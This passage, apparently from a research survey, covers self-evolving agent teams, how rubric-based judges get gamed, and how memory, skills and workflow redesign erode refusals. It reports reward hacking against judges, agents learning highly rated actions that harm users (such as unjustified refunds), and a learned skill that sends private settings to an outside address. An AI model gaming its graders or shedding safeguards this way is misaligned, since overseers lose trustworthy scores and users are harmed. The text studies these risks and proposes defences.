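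This could be a serious problem for research reports. For example, one criterion might be that every cited page must support its claim. The ResearchRubrics judge doesn't open cited pages, so violations might not predict low scores, and RuHarness would then never use the criterion to guide a change.

Changing standards also make progress hard to measure. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a benchmark can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed too. A simple precaution is to grade both the old and new teams with the original rubric and the current one. The original would reveal lost abilities, and the current one would show whether the team has improved in areas where it still had room to improve.

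### One model as designer, worker and judge

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision (MASS) gives the learning system even more control over its standard. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, had a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, design teams, play every role in them and grade the results. Unlike Meta-Team, MASS also changes the model's weights. Each cycle works as follows:

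1. The model writes a team design for a research task, with the agents' roles and instructions, the order of calls, and what each helper must report back.
2. Copies of the model carry out the design. The model compares the result with the best so far, keeps the better design, and uses its own criticism to write the next one.
3. The model runs the winning design for each task 18 times and ranks the results. It then trains on the records of up to 15 of the best runs.

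Lee and colleagues used eight training tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. They measured progress with two outside judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and kept the verdicts out of the learning process. On three other research tasks, the outside judges preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The results on public benchmarks were mixed:

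| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (score out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (fraction of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (normalised score) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The last two benchmarks use hidden tests to grade programming and computer tasks. The drops are about as large as the variation between trials, so they may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the research training helped with this kind of work.

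The gain on MLR-Bench, where agents write machine learning papers, came from finishing more papers. The original model delivered 31 of 60 and the trained model delivered 50, while the average score of a delivered paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88. The extra papers may have been on harder topics, so the lower average doesn't prove that quality fell. Better teamwork can't explain the gain, because the agents never delegated work on this benchmark.

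The self-grading model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after the first cycle and 93% after the second. This is encouraging because a model that grades itself might drift towards its own tastes, and Lee and colleagues never trained this one on the outside judges' verdicts, or on grading at all. But the outside judges are language models too, so people might still disagree with the verdicts.

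### How far a judge can be gamed

The clearest measurements of judge gaming come from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge model supplying the reward. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected.

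With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of apparent new progress that was false rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The judges made the same kinds of mistake throughout. For instance, they often credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave the running costs of two heat pumps when the criterion asked for costs and efficiency.

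Even with a stronger judge, the medical model learned to include more in its answers because the rubrics mainly rewarded that. About 90% of their weight went to including something, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. When the panel compared the trained model with the original, it preferred the trained one on 85.8% of questions if it used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% if it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

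These results are only indirect evidence about Meta-Team, because training changes a model's weights over hundreds of steps, while Meta-Team's lead researcher edits text files after 20 graded reports. Meta-Team's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the three models on the panel, so crude judging errors are probably a smaller risk. The rubric problem is more likely to affect Meta-Team. A specialist that adds expected topics to every report could raise the score for implicit requirements while making the reports longer and less accurate.

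Gaming also takes time to develop, at least in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, models in one such experiment began exploiting six of the eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

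However, agents can learn to please a grader without any training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents a memory of past cases and the ratings they had earned, then tested them on 40 new situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Averaged across the models, the agents chose a highly rated action that harmed the user or the business about 72% of the time, and never did so without the memory. One misleading score may be enough to teach an agent a bad rule. In a simulation of 100 customer service cases, an agent behaved steadily until it received a high rating for an unjustified refund, and it soon began offering refunds too freely.

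The evidence on written research is weaker. *Review Arcade* (2026) tested ten rounds of superficial edits to scientific papers in response to a model's review. The model's scores then rose for 36% of the papers, fell for 22% and stayed the same for 42%. Some of the higher scores may reflect clearer writing.

### A second judge and unseen criteria

A second judge helps because a team that has learned one judge's quirks will often not score well with another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family, on tasks unlike the training ones, and tracks how the gap between the two judges' scores changes. Suppose a team's score rises from 50 to 58 with the first judge but only from 44 to 45 with the second. The original 6-point gap may only mean that the second judge is stricter, but the gap's growth to 13 points suggests that most of the improvement appears only in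 the first judge's scores.

Sometimes both judges have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model trained to score well with a reasoning judge also fooled the stronger judge meant to expose it. People should therefore also read a sample of the reports, especially when both scores rise quickly. The review also describes a promising audit method, in which an agent with no information about the judge inspected training runs and flagged all six that involved gaming.

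A second judge using the same rubric would also have missed the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric. Detecting such a decline requires either an overall judgment or criteria that the team has never learned from. The criteria for Meta-Team's 81 held-out questions are unseen, but the same benchmark creators wrote them in the same style. Checking whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for would be a better test, because a team can't pass it just by learning what the usual judge looks for.

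When testing a new specialist, it is also better to show the second judge the reports written with and without it side by side, rather than one at a time. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that judges scoring research reports one at a time often tied reports of clearly different quality or ranked them in the wrong order. It also attributes 63.5% of judges' errors to features unrelated to the rubric.

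### Safeguards that the scores don't measure

A score for useful work doesn't show whether an agent still refuses harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested whether agents still refuse them after several kinds of changes the agents make to themselves, and later studies have identified some of the reasons agents stop refusing.

Lessons that an agent stores in memory from harmless tasks can make it less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in all seven models tested. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it summarised lessons from ordinary programming tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web requests without lessons and 51% with them. Padding its instructions to the same length without lessons gave 38%, so the content of the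 lessons caused the increase. The lessons described how to complete tasks but seldom when to stop. Adding memories of refusals helped, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests.

**Skills and tools.** A saved procedure can carry a harmful step into later work. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and wants it saved as the standard setup. Later, someone asks for the standard setup on a new project, and the agent sends out that project's settings too. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods on mixed sequences of malicious and ordinary tasks. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session with only ordinary requests.

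Agents also write and adopt unsafe programs. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents that created a tool for one task and reused it where security mattered behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents examined public software containing hidden malicious code, even the best model rejected only 7.3% of it.

In the experiment most relevant to a growing team, a system called AFlow started with one agent that wrote code and redesigned the workflow over 20 rounds to raise its score on programming problems. The winning design made three separate attempts and added a step to choose or combine the results. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

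Although nothing in the new design looked dangerous, Shao and colleagues found that the final step favoured the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. As a rough calculation, suppose each attempt independently ends in a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal. The team would then refuse only when all three attempts did, which would happen 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the actual result. The team's refusal rate could therefore have fallen this far without the individual agents becoming any less careful.

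A lead agent that asks several specialists and uses whichever one complies could cause this particular problem, though a citation verifier that reads one draft wouldn't. The results on memory and skills apply to a new specialist once it starts to collect notes, and the results on tools apply if it writes its own tools or adopts them from elsewhere. None of these studies tested a lead agent that recruits a specialist because of a low score, and the AFlow result comes from one redesign with one older model.

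### Approval, permissions and rollback

Most proposals for controlling self-made changes borrow from ordinary software development. The first requirement is to save enough to undo a change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system as its overall structure together with each agent's model, context and tools, where context includes prompts and memory. A saved version of a roster should include all of these, because a list of the team's members would not have shown a change such as Meta-Team's replacement of 119 notes about teammates with three new ones.

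The survey also discusses audit trails, rollback and monitoring. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes comparing an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval rules between versions, so that a reviewer can see when an agent has gained authority. It points out that this comparison can't block a change the reviewer rejects, so the system needs a separate mechanism for that. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends restricting, quarantining or reviewing changes that widen access to tools.

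The table applies the main measures to a new citation verifier:

| Measure | What it would involve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned roster | Save the whole team before the verifier joins | Recommended |
| Permission limits | Let it read drafts and fetch pages, but not edit other agents' files | Recommended |
| Audit log | Record the scores behind the change, who approved it and what the verifier did | Recommended |
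| Human review | Ask a person to approve the role and any later increase in its access | Recommended |
| Checks on self-written skills | Inspect a skill when the agent writes it and again when it is about to use it | Tested, with a large reduction in harm |
| Safety reminders | Tell agents to treat memories as references and to assess new tools for danger | Tested, with partial success |
| Rollback | Restore the saved team if scores or refusals fall | In use for falling scores, but untested for lost refusals |

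The best-tested measure is SafeEvolve, by Mao and colleagues. When an agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them without adding anything. When the agent later searches for a skill, the system favors useful, low-risk ones, and it retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. On one agent, SafeEvolve cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also removed some useful steps. A second version tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks first, and still cut harm by 16 percentage points while completing nearly as much ordinary work.

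Reminders take less effort but restore less of the lost safety. In Shao and colleagues' tests, telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety reminder to AFlow's final step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Asking agents to assess outside software before adopting it worked better, raising the best model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69%. Shao and colleagues also suggest scanning self-made tools before saving them, but didn't test this. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system with a similar check, which runs each new tool in isolation and has a separate agent look for ten types of security flaw.

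Human review is often recommended, but little evidence supports it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises testing new skills in isolation, then requiring a person's approval before the whole system can use them. A team that adds one or two agents per round could follow this advice for each new role, but a reviewer could hardly read every edit to every agent's notes. The new agent's job description would also not be enough for the reviewer, since AFlow's final workflow looked harmless on paper. Records of a few trial runs would be more informative.

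Rollback needs a trigger as well as a saved version. AGORA's gate reverts changes when the score drops, but its problems don't test refusals, so a team could lose its refusal behavior without triggering a rollback. Rollback also has to restore the file that caused the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that controls which block a harmful action usually leave in place the memory or workflow that led to it, so the agent may try again. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a self-modifying coding agent that runs under several of these controls, including reviews of each change, automatic crash recovery, a spending cap and an emergency stop. The evidence that they work in practice includes one incident in which a recovery mechanism activated after nearly all unsaved work was deleted.

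A team could create the missing trigger by running a fixed set of harmful requests before and after every change to the roster. Thirty requests would probably reveal a loss as large as AFlow's, since refusals would fall from about 11 to 2. Smaller losses take many more requests to detect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, lessons from harmless tasks raised the share of harmful requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out from 17% to 23%. A team would need roughly 700 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, assuming the results are independent.
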